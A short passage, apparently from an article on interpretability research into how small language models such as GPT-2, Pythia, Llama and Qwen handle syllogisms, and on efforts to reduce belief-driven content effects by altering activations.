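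Similar patterns appeared in small Pythia and Llama models, but small Qwen models suppressed the middle term at a different position. Larger versions of GPT-2 used more attention heads, and in more complex ways, so the circuit in GPT-2 Medium does not describe how current models reason.

Kim and colleagues did not try to remove the influence of everyday knowledge, but *FregeLogic* notes that other researchers have tried to reduce content effects by altering activations. A model that rejects every argument has a content effect of zero, so a useful vector would have to raise accuracy where belief and logic conflict without lowering it where they agree.
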